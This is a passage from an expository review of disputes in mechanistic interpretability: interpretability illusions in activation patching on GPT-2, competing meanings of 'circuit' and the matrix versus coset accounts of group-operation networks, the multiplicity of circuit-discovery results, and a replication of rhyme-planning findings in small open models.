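The third number, which normally carries *x*, still has its old value of 1. The patch takes a difference in the ignored number and spreads it over the first two, which switches on the second number, something no ordinary input could do. Someone who saw only the outputs would conclude that (1, 1, 0) carries *x* as well as the third number does.

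### The evidence from GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. In their task, a sentence introduces two people, such as Mary and John, and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model should answer "Mary". Wang and colleagues had earlier found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. The feed-forward part of layer 8 lies between these two groups but seemed to contribute little.

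The researchers used DAS to find one direction in the hidden activations of this feed-forward part and another in the residual stream just after layer 8. They measured how much each patch reduced the gap between the model's scores for the right name and the wrong one. A reduction of 0% means the patch has no effect. The patches are meant to make the model prefer the wrong name, which it does on average when the reduction is above 100%.

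| What the patch replaces | Feed-forward part of layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The part along the direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same, after removing the ignored part of the direction | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward part, most of the effect depended on a component that later computation ignores, and patching everything strengthened the right answer slightly. This matches the toy network, where patching along (1, 1, 0) works but patching the first two numbers together does not. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects, so Makelov and colleagues concluded that DAS had found a direction the model really uses.

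In another test, they replaced the feed-forward weights with random ones and trained a new direction. When they added the resulting change to the layer's real output, the effect was even stronger. Since a random layer has learned nothing about names, the success of such a patch is poor evidence that a layer has learned anything about them.

They also found directions in the larger GPT-2 XL that made it, for instance, place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Again, the effect vanished when they removed the ignored part or patched the whole activation. They showed that such patches are closely related to the ROME method for editing facts, which may explain why ROME can succeed even in layers that do not seem to store the fact.

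### The objection to "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the label "illusion". They saw these results as discoveries about how networks represent information across many neurons. They argued that a network's normal activations will vary partly in directions that don't affect later layers, so a correct direction can also include a part that doesn't affect them.

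They tried to prove this with the toy network. Everyone agrees that its third number, the direction (0, 0, 1), is the one that carries *x*. But changes to the hidden state affect the output only through their component along (0, 2, 1), and for (0, 0, 1) that component is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from *x* = 5 into *x* = 1 along the whole direction gives 5, while using only this component gives 1.8. The correct direction would therefore also count as an illusion under the test used to reject the direction in GPT-2.

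This calculation depends on a vector that is too short. The patching formula requires a length of 1, and when we rescale (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length, the output is 5 again. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the problem worse, but rescaling removes the problem. Their conclusion still holds in another form. The direction (1, 1, 0) also gives 5 when rescaled, so the properly scaled test can't distinguish the two directions in the toy network. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the layer's output has 768 numbers instead of one.

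They also doubted that there was much in GPT-2 to explain. The 46.7% patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpreted as a failure to find anything relevant. They noted that if a model's probability for the right name fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, the gap in scores would shrink by about 50% without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components usually produce an answer together, so three with effects as large as this patch's would be enough to reverse it. The gap in scores can reflect contributions too small to change an answer alone, which a count of changed answers misses.

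The criticism of the experiment on facts is harder to answer. Wu and colleagues pointed out that the experiment trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction might mean no more than "answer Rome", and they would not have used DAS that way. This objection doesn't apply to the experiment on names, which tested its direction on new names, places and sentence templates.

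### What the two sides agreed on

Nobody disputed that patching along (1, 1, 0) changes the toy network's output from 1 to 3. Wu and colleagues also reproduced the main GPT-2 results. Using the same model and data scripts, they changed the answer about 70% of the time by patching the residual stream and 4% by patching the feed-forward part, compared with 74.8% and 4.2% originally. They also agreed that the feed-forward part contains hardly any information about the names' positions.

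They disagreed about whether a direction like (1, 1, 0) is informative about the network. Wu and colleagues showed that we can also describe the toy network with the axes (1, 1, 0), (−1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which contribute *x*, −*x* and *x* to the output. The first two contributions normally cancel. Patching from *x* = 3 into *x* = 1 along the first axis gives an output of 3 − 1 + 1 = 3. On this view, (1, 1, 0) does carry *x*, and we can see this because the patch stops the first two contributions from cancelling.

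Makelov and colleagues had already considered this view and admitted that they had no definition of the true explanation with which to compare an illusory one. They still thought cancellation was unlikely in GPT-2, because strong signals should rarely cancel almost exactly, whereas they had argued that such directions should exist in almost every feed-forward layer between two components that communicate. They added that attention heads and layers in a real model do different jobs, so researchers have less freedom to mix them by choosing new axes.

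Part of the disagreement disappears if we state which question we are asking. If we want to know which changes to a hidden state would alter the output, (1, 1, 0) is a correct answer. If we want to know how the network gets from *x* to its output on ordinary inputs, a patch that works by switching on an inactive number is poor evidence. The illusion is then the conclusion that the model stores the variable there, not the direction itself. But a new definition won't settle the empirical question of whether the feed-forward part of layer 8 in GPT-2 contains signals that cancel.

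The two sides overlapped. Geiger helped to write parts of the 2023 paper, whose acknowledgements thank him for his "pushback on framing and narrative". He is also an author of both the reply and the conference version, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). The conference version keeps "illusion" in its title but attributes the effect to "naïve approaches" to patching, and adds that it seems strongest when there is little training data. It also corrects a footnote in the 2023 version that gave "causal tracing" as another name for activation patching, and describes the two as related but distinct. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* still cited the 2023 version in December 2025, but a citation doesn't show that researchers have accepted the label "illusion".

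The two sides give compatible practical advice, and a researcher can follow all of it without deciding what to call a direction that fails. Makelov and colleagues recommend looking for directions in the residual stream and checking how a patch works, not only whether it changes the answer. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on others.

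## "Circuit": when two accounts of the same behaviour conflict

Two teams trained the same kind of small network on the same mathematical task and disagreed about how it worked. Both called their findings "circuits". A third team then showed that each had found real properties of the same neurons. The dispute was mostly about facts, but researchers also use "circuit" to mean several different things.

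### Four senses of "circuit"

- Linked features: in 2020, Olah and colleagues used the word for a set of closely connected features in an image classifier, together with the weights between them. In one of their examples, neurons that respond to windows, wheels and car bodies feed into a neuron that responds to cars.
- Matrix products: in 2021, Elhage and colleagues described two circuits inside every attention head. The QK circuit determines which tokens the head attends to, and the OV circuit determines what it copies from them.
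- A subgraph for a task: in 2022, Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads that GPT-2 small uses in the task with Mary and John from the previous section.
- A graph of latents: other researchers connect SAE latents instead of heads or neurons, and estimate how strongly each latent affects the next.

The second sense differs most from the others. If *x* is the vector for the current token and *y* is the vector for an earlier one, an attention head's score for that pair is *x*ᵀ*W*_Qᵀ*W*_K*y*. If the head attends only to the earlier token, it adds *W*_O*W*_V*y* to the residual stream. The QK circuit is the product *W*_Qᵀ*W*_K, and the OV circuit is *W*_O*W*_V. Every head has both, whether or not it does anything useful, so researchers don't have to search for them. A subgraph for a task, by contrast, depends on the task, the test sentences and the score it has to reach.

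Researchers define even this third sense in different ways. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts any subgraph with a path from input to output as a circuit, and then measures how well it works. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word for a small subgraph that recovers much of the full model's performance. A subgraph that always gives the wrong answer is a bad circuit by the first definition and not a circuit by the second.

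Researchers can also describe a mechanism without using circuits. Barez and colleagues mention studies from the 1990s that grouped a network's activations into a few states and described reading a sentence as a series of moves between those states.

### How researchers find and score circuits

To search for a circuit, researchers usually treat a transformer as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and an edge connects two nodes if the second reads what the first wrote to the residual stream. A circuit *S* is a set of these edges. To test it, researchers run the model on a prompt but replace the signal on every edge outside *S* with an activation from another prompt (resampling), an average activation or zero.

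They then compare the outputs. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, define faithfulness as

*F*(*S*) = −average over prompts *x* of KL(*p*_M(· | *x*) ‖ *p*_S(· | *x*))

Here *p*_M gives the full model's probabilities for the next token and *p*_S gives the circuit's. The KL divergence is zero if they are identical and grows as they differ. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.8 and "John" 0.2, and the circuit gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is

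0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.4) ≈ 0.09

so this prompt contributes −0.09 to the average. Méloux and colleagues use a simpler score, circuit error, which is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the model give different answers. On this prompt the circuit makes no error, because both prefer "Mary".

Circuit discovery is the search for the circuit with the highest score, often among circuits of a fixed size. Researchers can't try every set of edges, since one common graph of GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. The ACDC method considers edges one at a time and removes each if doing so has little effect, while other methods use gradients to estimate each edge's importance.

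These scores compare only outputs, whereas faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense concerns reasoning. Circuit researchers also use different tests to compute the same score. If a circuit includes only one edge out of a head, an edge-level test keeps that edge alone, while a source-level test keeps all the head's outgoing edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that switching to the source-level test raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Readers therefore learn very little from a reported "circuit accuracy" unless the paper names the test.

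### Matrices or cosets?

The two teams disagreed about networks that learn to combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging objects. The 120 permutations of five objects form a group called S₅. The network receives two of them and has to predict the single permutation that has the same effect as performing one after the other. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), which still uses this task, trains on 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs and tests on the rest.

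S₃, the group of six permutations of three objects, is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose *a* swaps objects 1 and 2, and *b* swaps objects 2 and 3. Doing *b* and then *a* sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. Mathematicians write this as *ab*.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks solve the task with matrices. If we put the three objects at the corners of an equilateral triangle, every permutation becomes a rotation or reflection of the triangle, and a 2 × 2 matrix can represent it. A set of matrices that combine in the same way as the group is called a representation. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

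1. Look up the matrices for *a* and *b*.
2. Multiply them to get the matrix for *ab*.
3. For each possible answer *c*, multiply the result by the matrix that undoes *c*, and add up the numbers on the diagonal.

If *c* is correct, undoing it leaves the triangle as it was, which gives the highest possible score.

| Possible answer | What is left after undoing it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 1 (correct) | No change | 2 |
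| Any of the three swaps | A reflection | 0 |
| No change, or 1 to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 1 | A rotation by a third of a turn | −1 |

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same setup but proposes a different algorithm. A coset is the set of permutations you get by combining every member of a smaller group with one fixed permutation. In S₃, two permutations leave object 1 in place. Following each of them with a swap of 1 and 2 gives the two permutations that send 1 to 2, which form a coset.

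On this account, a neuron helps to check whether *ab* belongs to such a coset. The product *ab* sends object 1 to 2 if *b* sends 1 to the same object that *a* sends to 2. Suppose the network codes objects 1, 2 and 3 as −1, 0 and 1, and a neuron takes the code for the object that *a* sends to 2 and subtracts the code for the object that *b* sends 1 to. In the example, *a* sends object 1 to 2 and *b* leaves object 1 where it is, so the neuron computes −1 − (−1) = 0, which means that *ab* sends 1 to 2.

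Any other result means no and lowers the score of every permutation that sends 1 to 2. Because neurons replace negative numbers with zero, a second neuron with the signs reversed has to handle the remaining cases. S₃ needs nine such checks, one for each object and each place it could go, and only the correct answer passes all nine.

Both teams had substantial evidence. In Chughtai and colleagues' main network, two representations of S₅ explained 84.8% of the variance in the output scores. When they removed the part of the neurons' activity that matched the larger representation's matrix for *ab*, the network's loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. They found the same pattern in networks trained on seven groups.

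Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆. For over 99% of the neurons, knowing the coset helped predict the neuron's input. Removing the remaining neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks. When they replaced the rule that sets negative numbers to zero with one that makes them positive, the loss went down. Their account predicts this, since one neuron can then do the work of two, but they saw no reason to expect it from the matrix account. They agreed that the weights concentrated on particular representations, but found no evidence of matrix multiplication except in a simple case where each matrix is 1 or −1.

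### How the two accounts fit together

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) reconciled the two accounts in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*. (The lead author, Wilson Wu, is not the Wu who replied to Makelov and colleagues about "illusions".) They noticed that the networks use sets of vectors that the matrices only rearrange. In S₃, these vectors can be the corners of the triangle. If object 1 is at (−0.87, −0.5), object 2 at (0, 1) and object 3 at (0.87, −0.5), then the first coordinates are the codes −1, 0 and 1 multiplied by 0.87.

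The matrix for *a*, the swap of 1 and 2, has the rows (0.5, −0.87) and (−0.87, −0.5). Its lower-left entry, −0.87, is the code for object 1, which *a* sends to 2. In each of the other five matrices, the lower-left entry is likewise the code for the object that the permutation sends to 2. The number that the neuron uses for *a* is therefore both a matrix entry, as Chughtai and colleagues' account suggests, and the same for every permutation in a coset, as Stander and colleagues found.

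Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's input weights have the structure they describe if and only if both earlier observations hold. They also worked out how the neurons combine. In the simplest case there is one neuron for each pair of corners, so S₃ needs nine. Each neuron makes one of the comparisons described above, and its output weights raise the scores of some answers and lower others. For any two input permutations, the nine contributions add up to 1.73 for the correct answer and at most 0.43 for any other.

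Judging by the paper's analysis, the most important earlier mistakes were conceptual, although it doesn't sort them into types. Both teams found a property of individual neurons and inferred from it an algorithm for the whole network. Chughtai and colleagues said that the neurons multiply matrices but didn't explain how. Stander and colleagues' account allows many different codes, some of which would work badly, and leaves out a constant that the network adds to each output. It also doesn't explain why each neuron uses a single representation, since numbers that are constant on cosets generally mix several.

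Another conceptual mistake by Chughtai and colleagues was to expect representations with matrices of the same size to be equally simple for networks to learn. They were surprised that networks learned one 4 × 4 representation of S₅ much more often than another. Wu and colleagues explain this by the number of vectors that the matrices rearrange. The more common representation needs five vectors, and therefore 25 neurons, while the rarer one needs ten vectors and 100 neurons.

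Stander and colleagues had tested their account with causal interventions, such as reversing the sign of one input. Wu and colleagues repeated these on a network where they knew the coset account could not hold, and the results went in the same direction. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but the original results were only weak evidence for it.

A smaller part of the dispute was verbal. The teams presented their accounts as competing, although "made of matrix entries" and "constant on cosets" can describe the same number. Both teams also claimed their accounts were complete without defining "complete". Chughtai and colleagues wrote that they could "completely characterize" the circuits that networks learn, and Stander and colleagues wrote that they "completely reverse engineer" the network.

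Wu and colleagues proposed a way to test such claims. They wrote a program that uses an explanation to build an idealised network and then calculates how far the real network's scores can differ from it. In the S₃ example, the correct answer wins by 1.30. If the differences can reduce that margin by at most 1, the real network must also be right. A good explanation should guarantee high accuracy in less time than it takes to try every input. These are the averages for 100 networks trained on S₅:

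| Method | Guaranteed accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Wu and colleagues' account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | not given |

The 50.4% is an average over networks, with a guarantee close to 100% for about half of them and 0% for the rest. Many of the networks at 0% did not fit the new account, so Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks they trained. The 0% for cosets doesn't show that the coset account is wrong, because turning an informal explanation into a program involves choices, and Wu and colleagues accept that some of theirs may have been too pessimistic.

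Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) use this case in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* to argue for a new reviewing system. They call the two accounts "incomparable", but the two teams had used the same setup, and Wu and colleagues compared the accounts in detail.

Both vocabularies are still in use. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) extends cosets to networks that add numbers and keep only the remainder after division by a fixed number. If that number is prime, the group has no useful cosets, so the paper introduces "approximate cosets". *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) returns to representations and examines whether a network trained on any finite group learns them.

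### Many circuits for one behaviour

One description could cover both accounts of the permutation networks, but Méloux and colleagues showed that this isn't always possible. They trained a network on "exclusive or", which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute this. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first is 1 or only the second is. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which made it small enough for the researchers to test every possible circuit.

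"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" reports many circuits with no errors, and several valid interpretations of the same circuit. Two different algorithms also matched the network perfectly when tested by swapping activations between inputs. Better data would not help to choose between these explanations, because the search was already exhaustive. More than one explanation can meet the usual criteria for being correct.

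Bayat Makou and colleagues found something similar in real language models. They gave five Pythia models sequences such as "A B C D … A B C", which the model should continue with "D", and varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. ACDC produced 75 circuits, and circuits for rare tokens looked different from circuits for common ones. But edges found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most of the circuits alone recovered at least 99% of the performance.

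It would therefore have been a mistake to conclude that the models use different mechanisms for rare and common tokens. The tests could find real differences, as they did in six small networks that the researchers had trained to follow two separate rules.

### One model, one task and 15,840 analyses

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked how much a circuit depends on the analyst. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic. If they used circuits for this, two competent analysts ought to reach compatible conclusions. Mahale studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right name, and varied seven choices an analyst has to make, using only options from published software.

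One of the search methods crashed, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of them, no circuit met the required threshold. For each of the other 7,561, a fixed program produced a short statement about whether the behaviour depended on early, middle or late layers and whether the circuit was sparse, moderate or distributed.

Mahale then calculated how often two analyses led to different statements. For example, if four analyses gave the statements A, A, B and C, five of the six possible pairs would differ. In the real data, 73.2% of pairs differed. The most common statement (41% of the total) attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the second most common (28%) attributed it to late layers.

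| What the analysts agree on in advance | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Search method | 70.2% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size, with size also left out of the statement | 27.1% |

A shared definition of "circuit" that specified its size would remove much of the disagreement. But among circuits of the same size, more than a quarter of pairs still differed when the statement mentioned only layers, and an average of 27.5% differed on the full statement. The rate for the full statement varied widely with size. At 200 edges, 51% of pairs differed, while at 5,000 or more none did, probably because such large circuits include so much of the model.

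Mahale also reports that the median overlap between two circuits was only 4%, measured as the percentage of their combined edges that appear in both. This is less striking than it sounds, because the circuits ranged from 10 edges to 10,000. Even if a circuit with 10 edges lies entirely inside one with 500, the overlap is only 2%. We calculate from the sizes Mahale lists that in 47% of pairs one circuit was at least 25 times as large as the other, so their overlap could not have been above 4%.

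The low overlap would matter little if the circuits behaved alike, as they did in Bayat Makou and colleagues' study. Mahale tested this by comparing which sentences each circuit completed correctly. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), was 0.015 overall and below 0.05 at every size. Mahale concludes that the instability is "not one mechanism described in different words".

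This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on the size of the circuit, and 51% is about what guessing between two names would give. Circuits that inaccurate fail to explain the behaviour, so their disagreement is weak evidence about the model's mechanism. For the most accurate circuits, kappa can be low even when they agree on most sentences. If two circuits each make five mistakes in 100 sentences but never on the same sentence, they agree on 90 sentences, yet kappa is slightly below zero. A kappa near zero shows that their mistakes are unrelated, but the circuits could still share most of a mechanism.

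The study is still good evidence that clearer terms won't resolve every conflict. All 7,561 analyses used the same sense of "circuit", model, task and software, yet they led to contradictory statements about where the behaviour comes from. It is unknown how widely this result applies, because Mahale had not yet run a planned second study on Pythia 160M, and more than half of the analyses produced no statement. The circuits were not arbitrary either. For comparison, random circuits of the same size disagreed in 42% of pairs.

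### When the score prefers the worse circuit

One response to this variety would be to keep the circuit with the highest faithfulness score. Geng and colleagues tested this approach by comparing pairs of circuits of the same size. They measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts, then checked whether the circuit that did worse had a higher faithfulness score on other prompts.

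With resampling, this happened in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on which of four search methods had produced the circuits. The average loss was small, between about 0.9 and 2 percentage points. On a typical task, one point is about three of 300 test runs, so chance probably accounts for some of these cases. Other kinds of replacement led to larger losses. When the researchers made controlled changes to a known circuit for comparing years and replaced the missing signals with zeros, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 53% of pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points.

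Part of this conflict comes from the two meanings of a good match described earlier. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.55 and "John" 0.45. One circuit gives them 0.95 and 0.05, and another gives them 0.45 and 0.55. The first circuit gives the right answer, but its KL divergence is 0.69, compared with 0.02 for the second. The second circuit therefore gets the better faithfulness score despite giving the wrong answer. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures can disagree for this reason.

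But they also found a cause unrelated to definitions. Replacing the signals outside a circuit changes the inputs to the parts inside it, so a circuit can score well because it copes with artificial inputs. The researchers took 100 pairs of circuits that the score had consistently ranked wrongly and restored some of the original signals. In 96 cases, this reversed the ranking on new prompts too. They tried up to 50 sets of signals for each pair and needed only one to work, so this shows that the replaced signals can cause a wrong ranking, but not how often they are the main cause.

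### What makes two circuits "the same"?

Researchers often write about "the" circuit for a task, or report that two models have the same one. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five things this could mean:

- Function: the components do the same job.
- Position: they are in the same layer, or equally far through the network.
- Development: they appear at the same point in training.
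- Relations: they interact with other components in the same way.
- Configuration: they occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activations.

Attention heads from different training runs can be similar in when they develop but differ in their position in the model. Trott studied heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models of four sizes, with nine training runs for each size. In every size, these heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, but their positions varied much more. Trott measured only which tokens the heads attended to, which is not enough to establish what they do for the model.

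Whether two of the permutation networks have the same circuit can depend on the criterion used. Chughtai and colleagues found that different networks learned different representations, and concluded that the networks shared a general algorithm but not the specific circuits. Stander and colleagues described networks that used the same cosets but concentrated on different representations, so a researcher would conclude that they have the same circuit when comparing cosets but different circuits when comparing representations.

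Sun and Toneva (2026) offer a stricter criterion in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. Two explanations are equivalent if they fit exactly the same models. To estimate this, they make variants of each model by changing parts outside its circuit, which should leave the explanation intact. They then check whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. If the resemblance is about equal, the equivalence score is close to 1.

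They first tried this on networks built by hand to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted duplicates. Different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 with one another on average, but only 0.01 with the counting algorithms, so the measure can also detect partial similarity. On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13 with each other, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier studies that found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models.

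The method doesn't require a description of the algorithm, so two teams could use it without agreeing on whether to talk about matrices or cosets. But to apply it to real language models, they need to know which components are outside the circuit. Sun and Toneva took this information from the earlier studies, and analysts who start from different circuits could get different answers.

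## A replication of rhyme planning that confirmed one claim out of three

In April 2026, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reported the first independent replication of a well-known result about how a language model writes rhymes. In September, *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) divided that result into three claims and concluded that Jacopin's experiments supported only one, although his main measurement had hardly changed since April.

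The original result comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model could have improvised, choosing a rhyming word only at the end of the line, or planned, choosing "rabbit" first and then writing a line that led up to it. Language models produce one token at a time, and the researchers expected to find improvisation.

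### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

To study the model's internal steps, Lindsey and colleagues used a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but predicts a feed-forward block's output from its input. Both have latents, only a few of which are active at a time. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) chose to call transcoder latents "features" because they think the word better describes the latents' role in the computation.

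In a per-layer transcoder, each latent contributes to the output of one block. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. The predicted output at layer 3, for example, is

*ŷ*₃ = *W*₁₃*a*₁ + *W*₂₃*a*₂ + *W*₃₃*a*₃

Here *a*₁ lists how active the latents at layer 1 are, and the matrix *W*₁₃ turns these numbers into a contribution to layer 3. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents.

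Researchers can then build a replacement model that uses the latents instead of the feed-forward blocks. This model only approximates the original. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on about half of test prompts. To study a single prompt, researchers add back the remaining errors and keep the attention patterns fixed, so the outputs match exactly. The direct effect of one latent on a later one is then the first latent's activity multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. If a latent for words that rhyme with "it" has an activity of 2, and its connection to a "rabbit" latent has a weight of 1.5, it adds 3 to the "rabbit" latent's input.

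An attribution graph shows these effects as arrows from the prompt to a chosen output, usually after researchers have removed the least important ones. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. In a 2025 review of the method, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors compare these graphs to "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. The graph is also a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers have to test it by intervening on that model.

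### What happened at the line break

In the graph for "rabbit", latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the newline token at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. The "rabbit" latents contributed to a separate group of "say rabbit" latents, which were active just before the model produced the word.

Lindsey and colleagues then intervened on the activations one token at a time, suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" latents and adding a "green" latent from another poem. The intervention changed the probability of the final word only when applied at the newline. Another graph suggested that the "rabbit" latents also influenced the middle of the line, by promoting comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed these latents, the model wrote a different lead-up that suited "habit".

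They also added "rabbit" or "green" latents in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. A line about a peaceful night, for instance, became one about a meadow's "verdant green".

Lindsey and colleagues found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They suggested that the transcoder may have missed some latents, or that the model may not always plan. They also described their case studies as selected successes, because attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

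### The same spike in a different place

Nobody outside Anthropic can inspect Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations, so Jacopin tested the result on two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one example, he gave Gemma a four-line poem that was missing its last word. The third line ended in "about", and the fourth read "And found a hidden passage". He suppressed latents for words ending in "-out" and added a latent for "around", again intervening at one token at a time.

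The probability of "around" stayed near 0.00000005 at every position except the last, where it jumped to 0.457. On a chart, this is a flat line with a single spike, like Anthropic's. Jacopin called his chart a replication of Anthropic's, described the two as having "identical geometry", and called the last token the "planning site". He noted that Anthropic's planning site was the newline, but treated this as a difference in how far ahead the model commits to a rhyme.

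At the newline, Claude 3.5 Haiku still had a whole line to write, whereas Gemma had only one word left at the position where it was tested. Intervening on Gemma there can succeed by making "around" more likely as the next word, whether or not the model had a plan. Calling both positions the "planning site" made this difference easy to overlook.

### Three claims instead of one

In the September paper, Jacopin separated the original result into three claims:

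- One position: the intervention works at a single token and has no effect elsewhere.
- The line break: that token is the newline before the line, not the token just before the rhyme.
- A plan: latents for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line.

The first claim is compatible with improvisation. Only the other two make the result evidence of planning.

He tested them on seven combinations of a model, a transcoder and a rhyme ending. These covered four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and five pairings of model and transcoder, two of which he tested with two rhyme endings each. For every combination, he tried eight intervention strengths at every token of the prompt.

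The first claim held in all seven. The effect peaked at the final token in six of them and one token earlier in the seventh. Jacopin also reanalysed 444 pairs of a poem and a latent from his earlier experiments on Gemma and Llama. In 247 of them, the strongest effect was more than ten times that pair's typical level, and in all 247 it occurred at the final token.

Most of the effects were too small to change what the models wrote. The new word reached a probability of at least 0.1 in only two of the seven combinations, one with Gemma (0.48) and one with Llama (0.85). In one of the Qwen3 combinations, the word became 157 times as likely, but its probability was still only 0.0000045.

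Even the result that supports the first claim is weak evidence about rhyming. A reviewer had suggested that any intervention might have the most influence on the next word at the final token. Jacopin tested this by adding randomly chosen latents instead. For Gemma, all ten raised the probability of their own top word most at the final token, so the position of the spike isn't specific to the rhyme latent. However, none raised that probability above 0.000004, compared with 0.48 for the rhyme latent.

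Jacopin could not confirm the second and third claims. Intervening at the newline left the probability of the new rhyme word at its normal level in all seven combinations. He also checked whether each active latent promoted words with the upcoming rhyme. Latents that did were no more common at the newline than in the middle of a line. For Gemma, they made up 0.00% of active latents at the newline and 0.28% elsewhere.

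### Giving the models a whole line to plan

These prompts stopped just before the rhyme, so the models had little left to plan. Jacopin therefore ran another experiment in which the prompt stopped at the newline and the model had to write the whole fourth line. He collected 8,640 lines across four combinations of model and transcoder.

The intervention at the newline had a strong effect, but mainly on the first word of the line rather than the last. With one of Gemma's transcoders, "around" became the first word of 703 out of 720 lines. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with "about". The number of lines ending in "-ound" rose from 21 to 38, but without those ending in "around" itself, it rose only from 17 to 23, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

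Jacopin also argued that the intervention removed "-ound" rhymes that the model would otherwise have produced. Among lines without the word "around", he found 17 such rhymes in 715 lines normally and none with the intervention. But the intervention put "around" in so many lines that only 17 were left without it. At the normal rate of 2.4%, we would expect fewer than one rhyme in those 17 lines. The experiment gives no good evidence that intervening at the newline either added or removed these rhymes.

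The most informative test used activation patching, which needs no transcoder. Jacopin took pairs of poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each. He copied Gemma's entire activation at the newline from one poem into the other, at every layer, and had the model write the fourth line. The model switched to the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 without patching. The difference could be due to chance, and the experiment was large enough to detect a rate of about 1.4%.

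The activations at the newline differed between the two poems, so they contained some information about the third line's last word, but Gemma made little or no use of it when choosing the rhyme. The patch left the third line unchanged, so Gemma could still attend to that word directly. The result therefore counts against a plan stored at the newline, but it doesn't show exactly when Gemma chooses its rhyme. It covers only one model because Llama rhymed too rarely on these prompts.

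### Two kinds of "planning feature"

The two teams also intervened on different kinds of latent. Lindsey and colleagues traced the causes of the word "rabbit" back through an attribution graph. Their "planning feature" was a latent that was active at the newline and contributed to the rhyme several words later.

Jacopin instead compared the vector each latent adds with the vectors for every word in the model's vocabulary, and kept latents that clearly promoted particular words. This method selects latents for their effect on the next word. In Anthropic's graph, the closest equivalents are the "say rabbit" latents at the end of the line, not the "rabbit" latents at the newline.

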